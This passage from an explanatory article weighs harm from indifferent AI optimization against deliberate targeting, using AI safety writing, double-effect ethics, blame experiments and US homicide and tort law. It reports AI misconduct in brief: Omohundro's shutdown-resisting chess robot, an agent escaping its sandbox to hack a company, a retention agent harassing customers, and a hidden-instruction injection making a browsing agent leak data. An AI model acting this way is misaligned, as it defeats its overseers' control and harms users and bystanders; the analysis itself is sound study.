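# Weighing harm from indifferent optimization against harm from deliberate targeting in AI policy

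## What is the difference between indifferent optimization and deliberate targeting?

In deliberate targeting, a person or group uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to harm chosen victims or to knowingly gain at their expense. In indifferent optimization, an AI system pursues an objective that gives no weight to some people's interests, and can harm them as a side effect. Courts, legislators, platforms and AI developers often treat the two differently, but disagree about whether to do so.

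Voice-cloning fraud is a clear case of deliberate targeting. A fraudster feeds a few seconds of a young man's speech into a voice generator, then calls the man's grandmother and begs for bail money in his voice. The software does what the fraudster asks, and the woman he chose loses the money.

Suppose a video app orders clips by how long each viewer will probably watch. Over some weeks, the ranking software detects that certain accounts stay longest on clips about dieting, so it shows them more of those clips. The accounts belong to anxious teenagers, and some of them stop eating properly. Nobody at the company chose to target those teenagers, and the code doesn't refer to their health.

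### Objective, proxy and side effect

An objective is the quantity that a system's choices are meant to increase. A video company may want satisfied viewers, but satisfaction is hard to measure, so its engineers maximize minutes watched instead. Minutes watched is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

A proxy can differ a good deal from what it stands for without doing damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of routes from AI to catastrophe, gives a condition under which this holds. If the proxy equals the human evaluation times a positive constant, plus another constant, both rank every course of action in the same order, so the best by one is also the best by the other. Problems arise when the course that scores highest on the proxy is one that people would reject. For example, minutes watched may match viewers' satisfaction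 well enough on football and cookery clips, but not on a clip that a viewer cannot stop watching and later wishes she had never seen.

A side effect is a change in the world that the objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the list of things to protect has no obvious end. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the ...", and a system that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. Leaving the vase out of the objective has the same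 effect as giving it a value of zero, even if nobody decided that it was worthless.

### A ranker with one adjustable weight

A small calculation makes the difference exact. Suppose a ranker scores each item by this rule:

score = minutes watched + *w* × harm

Item A earns 10 minutes and does no harm. Item B earns 12 minutes and does 3 units of harm. The table gives their scores for three values of *w*, along with the scores for a harmless version of B that also earns 12 minutes.

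| Ranker | *w* | Item A | Item B | Harmless B | A or B? | B or harmless B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 | B | tie |
| Caring | −1 | 10 | 9 | 12 | A | harmless B |
| Malicious | +1 | 10 | 15 | 12 | B | original B |

"Caring" and "malicious" are labels for the sign of a number here, and imply no feelings in the software.

Someone who sees only that the ranker put B ahead of A cannot tell whether it is malicious, indifferent or slightly careful about harm, since all three can produce that ranking. B beats A whenever 12 + 3*w* is more than 10, or *w* is above −2/3. A company could set *w* at −0.5, truthfully announce that its ranker penalizes harm, and still show the teenagers exactly what it showed them before.

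The three rankers differ in how they compare B with a harmless version of it. The caring ranker prefers the harmless version, the indifferent ranker ranks the two equally, and the malicious ranker prefers the original because the harm was part of what it valued. This comparison can be called the removal test, which removes the harm, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the chooser has lost anything it valued.

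*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines a closely related scoring rule, *U* − *λh*, where *U* is how well things turn out for the person affected, *h* is harm and *λ* is the agent's aversion to causing it. An agent is "harm indifferent" if *λ* is zero, "harm averse" if it is positive and "harm seeking" if it is negative. This *λ* is the ranker's *w* with the sign reversed.

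They also define an action as harming someone to the extent that she would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action instead. The 3 units of harm in the example are therefore meaningful only once the default is specified. A teenager who watches B may be worse off than if she had watched A, but no worse off than if she had opened a rival app.

Their medical example shows how easily an objective misses this sort of harm. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Another treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so software that maximizes survival would rate the two equally. But half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so one patient in ten dies because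 of the doctor rather than the disease.

This indifference is subtler than the video feed's. The feed's objective gives no weight to teenagers' health, while this one counts patients' lives fully and ignores only whether the treatment caused a death. Engineers can deliberately build systems that take that into account. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains systems on the outcome minus a penalty times the harm rate, measured against a reference action.

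The removal test works cleanly only if the harmless version holds viewers just as long. If it holds them for 11.9 minutes instead of 12, the indifferent ranker goes back to the harmful one. There may also be no harmless version. If the dieting clips hold attention because they feed the anxiety, then the harm is producing the viewing time, and it becomes harder to call it a side effect.

The fraudster is targeting the grandmother, because he chose her and his plan works only if she loses the money. But the removal test puts him with the indifferent ranker, since he probably has no wish to see her poor and would take the same sum just as happily if it came from nowhere. The test identifies malice, and deliberate targeting is broader than malice. It includes both the stalker who sends fake nude pictures to torment a former girlfriend and the thief who harms his victim only to get the goods.

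### Indifferent does not mean accidental

In criminal law, mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, has four grades of it. A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, "whatever his affirmative desire", in the words of a 2021 judgment quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not. How much punishment or liability each grade carries is a separate question.

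The same judgment, *Borden v. United States*, which FindLaw reproduces, describes two drivers who illustrate the removal test. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices, imagined a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, and a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, knowing he will hit him. The getaway driver "would prefer a clear road", so removing the pedestrian would leave him better off, while removing the neighbour would leave the other man with no reason for his trip. The getaway driver was indifferent to his victim but knew he would hit him, and Kagan held that both drivers had used force against another person within the meaning of the federal sentencing law before the court.

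Companies can be in that position too. Suppose the video company launches its feed in January, with *w* at zero and no idea that the software will find the dieting clips, and doesn't change the software over the next six months. Failing to check is negligence if a reasonable company would have checked and the lapse is gross enough. In March a staff researcher warns of a serious risk to teenagers, and her managers leave the feed running without good reason, which looks like recklessness. By June she has found that about one in 10,000 of the feed's 100 million viewers has developed an eating disorder because of it. The managers now have good grounds to expect that the feed will harm thousands more people, though they could not name one. It is debatable whether a court would call that knowledge.

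The people responsible for the same indifferent system can therefore have almost any state of mind, from innocence to something close to knowledge. The word "accident" obscures this range. Amodei and colleagues use it for side effects and several other failures, and describe an accident as a case in which a system designed for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results". That description fits January but not June, when a report on a manager's desk shows the result. Sienicki and Sienicki use "accidental" more narrowly, for harm that nobody intended, without implying random behaviour or a broken component. A system can cause such harm by doing its assigned task very well.

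### Whose mind?

The January-to-June story involves only one company, but real cases usually involve a developer who builds the system, a deployer who puts it into service, and a user who gives it a task. In the voice-cloning case, the user intends the harm, while the other two may be indifferent to it. The website that sold him access to the voice generator may know that some of its customers are criminals, or may have deliberately avoided finding out. The laboratory that trained the model may have foreseen that people would use it for fraud, but not that anyone would target this grandmother.

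*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through tools such as browsers and messaging accounts. Harm is intentional or unintentional depending on the intent of the operator, the person or firm that builds and deploys the agent. A romance-scam agent that converses with hundreds of victims does intentional harm, because the operator deployed it for that purpose. The harm is unintentional when an operator instructs a customer-retention agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. The paper adds that this label doesn't settle how bad the harm is or whether the operator must answer for it.

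One of Chocron and colleagues' examples doesn't fit neatly into their scheme. A browsing agent reads a web page on which someone has hidden an instruction, and begins to send out private data. They classify this as unintentional harm because the operator is benign. But whoever hid the instruction may have wanted exactly this result, which would make it deliberate targeting with somebody else's agent as the tool. Before concluding that nobody intended a harm, one has to consider outsiders as well as the developer, deployer and user.

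Whether the software itself can have intentions in a sense that matters to law is a separate question, and there are competing formal definitions of intention. Its beliefs about harm may be easier to determine. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm a system expects from a decision by comparison with a default decision. It then derives, under stated assumptions, limits on that expectation from the system's outward behaviour, which suggests that observers could infer it approximately from data. Even knowing exactly how much harm a system expects would not settle how much weight the system gives that harm, since a ranker could estimate harm perfectly and give it zero weight.

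### How AI safety writers came to stress indifference

The writers who founded AI safety as a field spent much effort replacing the picture, common in popular stories, of a machine that turns on its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest, treated indifference as a danger alongside hostility as early as 2001, when he asked in the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether an AI's actions will be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile".

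In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognize expressions of human happiness and treat those expressions as their own values. This led to an early dispute. Yudkowsky criticized the idea in a draft chapter, Hibbard objected, and Yudkowsky (2006) defended the criticism in *Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists. The proposal is weak because an expression of happiness is a proxy for happiness, and a powerful enough optimizer may find ways to produce the expression without the happiness.

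The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), and contains the still-quoted line "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you". The rest of the sentence explains that this indifference is dangerous because people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI able to rearrange matter on a vast scale. He argued that such an AI is fatal unless its criterion for choosing specifically includes what happens to living things. In the ranker's terms, *w* = 0 is already enough to kill, and safety needs a *w* well below zero. The editors likewise put AI under "Risks from unintended consequences", with climate change and pandemics, and kept "Risks from hostile acts" as a separate part. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* leaves motive out of its basic scheme, which sorts dangers by scope, intensity and probability.

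In a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described how indifferent optimization could cause harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript he posted the next year, Omohundro (2009) asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful one will act to prevent that. It will also try to acquire more computing power and energy, because these help with almost any goal. In the process, he said, "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt." Omohundro compared the robot to a sociopath obsessed with chess, which is again a psychological description, but of unconcern rather than hatred.

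"Instrumental convergence" is the current name for the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Yudkowsky presented the claim to the economist Bryan Caplan using the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is paperclips and which has no ill will toward anyone. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice" and found some of the accompanying claims too full of jargon to judge.

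Others thought the argument proved too much. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected in its post *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) that on Omohundro's account people would have to fear even simple chess algorithms. That is unfair to Omohundro, whose claim was about sufficiently powerful systems. A program that can only output chess moves cannot seize a power supply. Still, his argument does have a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki, who defend the view that dangerous AI need not be malevolent, concede that an incentive in an idealized model does not show that a trained system will act on it. Showing that requires evidence about the particular system, its abilities and the safeguards around it. Some such evidence came in 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked the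 AI company Hugging Face.

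## Is it worse to harm people on purpose than through indifference?

Many moral philosophers hold that intended harm is harder to justify than harm the agent merely foresees. The best-known version of this view is the doctrine of double effect, which descends from Thomas Aquinas's justification of killing in self-defence. The doctrine sometimes permits causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

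The usual illustration, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, involves two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that his bombs will also kill civilians. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the tactical bomber's act can be permissible, even if both pilots are certain to kill the same number of people.

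Joseph Mangan's 1949 version of the principle of double effect permits an act that causes harm as a side effect only if the act is good or at least neutral in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect does not produce the good one, and there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. Michael Walzer argued that the agent must also try to limit the harm, even at some risk or loss to himself.

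An indifferent agent fails these conditions. Suppose the tactical bomber can hit a factory at noon, when the school next door is full, or at midnight, when it is empty, and he picks noon because he prefers to sleep at night. He doesn't intend the children's deaths, but Walzer's condition rules out his choice. A video company that leaves a harmful feed running to save the cost of a fix is in a similar position. So double effect is more lenient towards people who reluctantly accept a harm for a good enough reason, but that leniency doesn't generally extend to people who couldn't be bothered to avoid the harm.

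### Using people

It is often hard to say exactly what an agent intends. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead until it surrenders, and he could be delighted if they all came back to life afterwards. The voice-cloning fraudster could likewise say that he intended to have the money, not to make the grandmother poor. If intended means are defined this narrowly, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive", a problem McMahan (1994) discusses in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

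Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, instead distinguished cases by whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm through it. Quinn called this direct agency, and it doesn't require that the harm itself be useful. The terror bomber needs people in the city, so an evacuation would ruin his plan, while the tactical bomber would welcome one. The fraudster needs a grandmother to defraud, so taking away the victim would ruin his plan too, which puts him with the terror bomber. The removal test puts him with the indifferent ranker because it takes away only the harm.

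Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because it involves an offensive "presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". He thought it could sometimes be justified, but that it required a larger benefit than the same harm would without direct agency.

If Quinn is right, some indifferent optimization is closer to exploitation than to pollution. The company behind the video feed deliberately gets teenagers to watch and earns its money from their watching, which harms some of them. That looks like direct agency, although nobody at the company wanted to hurt them. A factory whose smoke drifts over a village is different, because the owner would do just as well if the villagers moved away.

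Profiting from people you harm may not amount to using them. A restaurant that serves bad oysters profits from the people it makes ill, but few would accuse it of using them. The restaurant presumably differs from a video app because its diners consent by choosing to come in. Viewers choose to open the app too, but it is debatable how far a 14-year-old consents to a feed that engineers have tuned to keep her there.

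Quinn's test also counts against acts that most people accept. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient deliberately involves the patient in a plan that may kill them. In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, Reibetanz (1998) objected that Quinn's justification would condemn some plainly permissible acts, because people can perform them for the very reasons he finds offensive.

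### Judging acts and judging agents

Judith Thomson asked what one should tell a pilot who wants advice before a bombing raid. He needs to know what the target is, how many people live near it and how much the raid will help to end the war. It would be very odd to tell him that everything depends on what he intends when he releases the bombs. Thomson concluded that believers in the doctrine of double effect confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is bad.

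Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) builds a general theory on the separation between whether an act is permissible and what Scanlon calls its meaning. In this theory, an agent's reasons affect the act's meaning, and so how others may properly blame him, but they don't usually make a permissible act impermissible. *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard's review of the book, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but for contemptible reasons.

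Scanlon can condemn terror bombing without appealing to the pilot's intentions. On his account, the exception that lets armies use deadly force covers attacks on things of military use, with no more harm to civilians than necessary. A raid on housing has no such target, so the exception does not cover it.

One reply in defence of double effect, noted by Wołk, is that Scanlon criticizes an absolutist version in which permissibility depends solely on intention, whereas Mangan's version has four conditions. A deeper reply is that people choose plans, and an intention is part of a plan. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, an essay defending the principle, applies it to the "action plan". On this view, a plan to frighten a government by killing civilians is wrong even if the pilot hates carrying it out, and his misgivings matter only when we judge his character.

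Different plans also lead to different conduct later. Michael Bratman observed that if moving some troops would prompt the civilians to evacuate, the terror bomber has a reason not to move the troops that the tactical bomber lacks.

Thomson and Scanlon are probably right about most rules for AI. A rule has to guide people before they act, and officials can rarely tell why someone acted. A ban on cloning a person's voice without her permission, for example, covers a fraudster without anyone having to investigate his motives. But Bratman's observation explains why investigators still care about intention. A fraudster will look for another victim if the first one hangs up, whereas a company that harms people inadvertently has no reason to look for more victims.

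### Indifference as a fault

People blame each other for indifference as well as for intending harm. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. In a passage quoted in the book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, he imagines someone treading on his hand. The pain may be the same whether the person does it by accident while trying to help, out of "contemptuous disregard for my existence", or from "a malevolent wish to injure me". But he would resent the disregard and the malevolence in a way that he would not resent the accident.

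Nomy Arpaly reaches a similar result by appealing to quality of will, roughly how much a person cares about what matters morally. On her account, people deserve blame when they do wrong out of ill will or because they have too little good will. Indifference is a shortage of good will, so it is a ground for blame even without ill will. Someone who accepts this can still think that indifference is a serious fault and that malice is usually worse.

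This account can apply to companies even though they don't feel contempt. They have procedures for deciding what counts, and a harm can drop out of those procedures even if every employee is decent. Reza Lahroodi gave the example of a church committee whose members are all open-minded, but which is closed-minded as a body because of social pressure among them. At the video company, one team may be responsible for viewing time, another for lawsuits, and nobody for eating disorders. When a researcher warns of the danger in March and the company keeps the feed on, its decision shows how little weight it gives to the teenagers' health.

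The teenagers can reasonably complain that the company disregarded them, even if the blame belongs to particular managers and whoever set their bonuses. Their complaint is weaker for January, before anyone knew about the problem. A company disregards people if it never looks for problems because it doesn't care, but not if it looks carefully and misses one.

The ranking software is different because it has no will. Strawson contrasted the perspective of participants in ordinary relationships, who resent and forgive each other, with an objective attitude, in which one treats somebody as a thing to manage or train. Only the objective attitude fits software with no will. Giving harm zero weight is a defect in the software's design, and resenting the software makes no more sense than resenting a lift door that closes on someone's arm. A philosopher who thinks that having goals is enough for having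 a will could extend Arpaly's account to advanced AI agents, but that view of the will is controversial.

### What people count as intended

In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave people in a New York park a short story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. About 82 per cent of readers said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Among other people who read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

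The chairman is an indifferent optimizer who correctly predicts the damage, and most people called that damage intentional. This complicates the doctrine of double effect, because it suggests that people sometimes decide an act is wrong first and then describe it as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker. Readers who say he intended the death, but that someone who diverts the trolley to save five people only foresaw it, have probably let their moral judgment affect how they describe what each person intended.

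It is unclear how far Knobe's result generalizes. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* suggests that his particular story may produce the effect, since most everyday intentional actions aim at something good. Other trolley experiments do give double effect some support. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people find a sacrifice least acceptable when the harm is intended and also involves physical force against the victim, so the intuition may be partly a reaction to physical force.

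Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments separated what an agent wanted and believed from what happened. Judgments of wrongness depended mainly on the agent's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended a good deal on whether anyone got hurt. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports how permissible 27 people found various acts. They rated failed attempts at harm as less permissible than accidental harm, with scores of 2.32 and 3.48. Acts with no bad intention and no bad result scored 5.86, and successful attempts at harm scored 1.29.

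Most of these experiments compare intention with accident, and indifference is neither. In *Moral contamination*, for example, average blame for knocking a child down and breaking the child's arm was 6.64 when the act was intentional and 0.88 when it was not. That gap is little help in predicting how much people would blame someone who saw the child in the way and kept running. Knobe's chairman is closer to the cases that matter here, and people didn't treat the harm he caused as an accident.

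### Intended harm looks bigger

People also perceive more damage when the harm is intentional. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. In one version he made a mistake, and in the other he did it deliberately so that they would work harder. The loss was identical, but readers of the deliberate version rated the harm 39 per cent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

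In a follow-up with 55 people, the harm was a water shortage. Participants saw the costs flash up one by one, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and then estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. Those who thought the harm was unintentional guessed $2,753 on average, and those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose guessed $5,120. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the error persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate and when they provided a separate space for punitive damages.

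Later studies had similar results. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found that judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intended harms as more severe than equally serious accidental harms. If anything, the gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated intended harms about the same as everyone else did but accidental harms lower. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* found that perceived harm averaged 4.49 when the person borrowing from another culture had bad intentions and 2.32 when the intentions were good.

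People are sometimes right to judge intended harm as worse. An insult hurts partly because someone meant it, and employees whose boss cut their pay on purpose have reason to fear that he will do it again. But intent can't change the sum of a list of prices, so the water-shortage experiment is the best evidence that intent distorts people's estimates of harm.

### Blame when software does the harm

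If people react to motives, they should react less when the wrongdoer is a program. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the main study, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications gave women low ratings. The screener was a personnel specialist for some readers and a self-learning algorithm for others. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the algorithm. Readers saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

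The first 240 participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Five replications, including one with about 1,500 people in the UK, found the same effect, ranging in size from small to large. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the gap was wider for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work is unlikely to explain it.

People's outrage at the company itself, however, did not differ significantly after they read about the discrimination. It averaged 65 if the company had used an algorithm and 60 if it had used a human. People had disliked the use of an algorithm even before they knew that it discriminated. Outrage was also higher when the programmers came from a firm with a reputation for treating women badly than when they came from an egalitarian firm (5.83 versus 4.96 on a seven-point scale). The higher figure was almost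 the same as for a human discriminator. People seem to excuse the algorithm and look for prejudice in the humans behind it.

In the last study, Bigman and colleagues asked men whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Average agreement was 67 for the human screener and 49 for the algorithm. The instructions had explained that such a claim requires intentional prejudice, so the men may have rated the algorithm lower because they were sensibly applying the rule.

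In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described to participants an AI that hacks bank accounts to make money. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants' blame averaged 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, blame fell to 50 for the user and rose to 74 for the AI. Giving the AI its own goal of gaining power made almost no further difference. Participants blamed people more for the same conduct, giving 94 to a human who chose to hack after an AI had told him to make money.

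Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and in the other it never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, which fits the idea that not bothering to check for danger is a serious fault. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the developer's conduct, because the user had criminal aims in the first version and innocent ones in the second.

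Blaming the software can leave the victim worse off. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for unintended harms, such as an AI's deletion of business data. Just over a third gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked for a new division. One juror had given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company deploying the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, then changed this to 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user.

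In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of that was rescaling, in which jurors kept the other three parties' shares in roughly their original proportions. After allowing for rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. A larger share of fault for the victim usually means less compensation, although her loss hasn't changed.

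### Blame or loss?

A grandmother who loses $5,000 needs $5,000 back, whether a thief tricked her or a badly designed banking program emptied her account. Compensation should match the victim's loss, and punishment should depend on how blameworthy the actor is. But people find it hard to separate the size of a loss from the blame for it, so a policy that relies on their sense of how bad a harm is will tend to count intention twice, first in assigning blame and again in estimating the damage.

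Prevention is harder because public money and engineers' time are limited. Ames and Fiske suggest that governments sometimes overspend on harms that seem highly intentional, such as terrorist attacks, when the same money might do more good against malnutrition. If the aim is to reduce loss, a dollar stolen should count the same as a dollar lost through carelessness. Intention still matters as evidence, because a determined attacker will adapt to new defences. The fear a stalker causes is also part of the victim's loss. An estimate of harm can include both effects without giving extra weight to malice itself.

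Quinn's followers would say that this leaves something out, because using someone wrongs them in addition to any harm it causes. They may be right, and a government could decide to spend more on preventing that wrong. It should then say how much more it is willing to spend, and keep that figure separate from its estimate of the damage.

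## How does the law grade harm by state of mind?

Criminal law grades a killing mostly by what the killer wanted, knew or should have known. Civil law, which decides who pays for a loss, uses coarser grades and sometimes makes a defendant pay regardless of his state of mind.

### One death under the Model Penal Code

Suppose a self-driving delivery van kills a cyclist, and the fleet's manager had sent it there. The table shows what crime he has committed under the *Model Penal Code*, depending on his state of mind. State laws vary, but by 1983 the Code had influenced new criminal codes in 34 states.

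| What the manager did | State of mind | Crime | Ordinary maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the van at a cyclist he hated | Purpose | Murder | Life |
| Saw the cyclist lying in the road and sent the van over him to save time | Knowledge | Murder | Life |
| Switched off the van's braking in a crowded street for a bet | Recklessness with extreme indifference | Murder | Life |
| Read a warning that the vans miss cyclists at dusk, and kept them running | Recklessness | Manslaughter | 10 years |
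| Never opened the warning, in a gross lapse of care | Negligence | Negligent homicide | 5 years |
| Made every reasonable check before a sensor failed | None of these | None | None |

The manager who wanted to save time would have preferred an empty road, so the removal test distinguishes him from the one who hated the cyclist. The Code does not make this distinction, and both are guilty of murder under it.

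Intent matters much more if the cyclist jumps clear. The manager who hated him is guilty of attempted murder and faces up to 10 years in prison. The manager who ignored the warning has committed only the misdemeanour of recklessly endangering another person, which carries a maximum of one year. The manager who made the bet has probably committed the same misdemeanour. The manager who never opened the warning has committed no crime against the cyclist. Prosecutors therefore have little to charge anyone with when an indifferent system has endangered people but not yet harmed them.

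Purpose also matters for people who help. Under the Code, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime, so knowing about it isn't enough. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Two executives pleaded guilty and three others were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A voice-cloning website that sells the same service to everyone looks more like FedEx, even if it knows some buyers are fraudsters, but it would look more like Backpage if it taught them to sound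 like a frightened grandson.

### When indifference is murder

Stanley Neitzel repeatedly fired a rifle directly at his girlfriend, Irene Reedy, while she sat on the ground. Many of the bullets struck the ground within an inch of her before one hit her in the head and killed her. Witnesses couldn't tell whether he was punishing her for drinking his vodka, frightening her, showing off his aim or just having fun. In *Neitzel v. State* (1982), the Court of Appeals of Alaska upheld his conviction for second-degree murder, which did not require proof that he meant to kill her.

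The judges relied on the official commentary to the Model Penal Code, which justifies treating such killings as murder. It argues that killing on purpose is so serious because it demonstrates "precisely such indifference to the value of human life". On this view, extreme indifference is what makes malicious killing so bad, and some reckless killers show just as much of it.

Ordinary recklessness is only manslaughter, so a jury has to decide how extreme the indifference was. The Court of Appeals of Alaska listed four factors: the social value of the conduct, the size of the risk, how much the defendant knew about it, and any precautions he took. A drunk driver may have only one chance in a thousand of killing or seriously injuring someone on the way home, and that can be enough for manslaughter. Murder requires a much greater risk, and the court's example was Russian roulette, which has a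 one-in-six chance of disaster and no social value.

These odds are hard to apply to software that repeats a small risk many times. Suppose each trip at dusk has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a cyclist, and the manager's fleet makes 50,000 such trips. Each trip is safer than the drunk driver's, but the decision to keep the vans running has a more than 99 per cent chance of killing somebody. The court's examples each involve a single act, so they don't settle whether a jury should use the risk of one trip or of all the trips together. The vans deliver things people need, which counts in the manager's favour.

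A California case more closely resembles deploying a dangerous system after being warned. Marjorie Knoller kept two huge dogs that had killed livestock and, in about 30 incidents, had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. As Just Security recounts, California's Supreme Court held that implied malice, which is enough for murder there, requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. A judge later reinstated her murder conviction.

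States also grade this kind of murder differently. It is second-degree murder in Alaska, but under the Colorado statute in H2O's online casebook *Homicide*, it is first-degree murder if the killer shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life generally" and knowingly creates a grave risk of death. The word "generally" fits someone who endangers whoever happens to be there, as many indifferent systems do.

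Companies rarely face this sort of charge and are convicted even less often. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank Ford allegedly knew was dangerous. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

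### Intent in civil law

In 1951, five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it. She fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that he hadn't meant to hurt or embarrass her. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back because that finding didn't settle whether he had committed battery. If he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, the law would treat the result as intended. A student summary on Casebriefs adds that knowing of a grave risk is not enough. When the case returned, the trial judge found that Brian had known, and awarded Garratt $11,000.

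The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, defines intent the same way, as either purpose or knowledge that the result is substantially certain. Its commentary restricts the knowledge test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in a limited area. Without that limit, the test would seem to cover the video company's managers in June, who have good grounds to expect that their feed will give thousands more people eating disorders. It would also make anyone who built enough bridges or ran enough trains an intentional wrongdoer, since some workers and passengers are sure to be hurt.

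The restriction is understandable, but it oddly means that a five-year-old who moves one chair can commit an intentional wrong, while managers who foresee 10,000 injuries to strangers probably don't. The difference matters in practice because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured intended. The teenagers' lawyers would probably have to argue negligence or a defective product rather than an intentional wrong.

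### The price of a safeguard

A person is negligent if he takes less care than a reasonable person would. Judge Learned Hand, who later advised the drafters of the Model Penal Code, put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

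*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $2 million and removes a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss to other people. Its expected benefit is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent.

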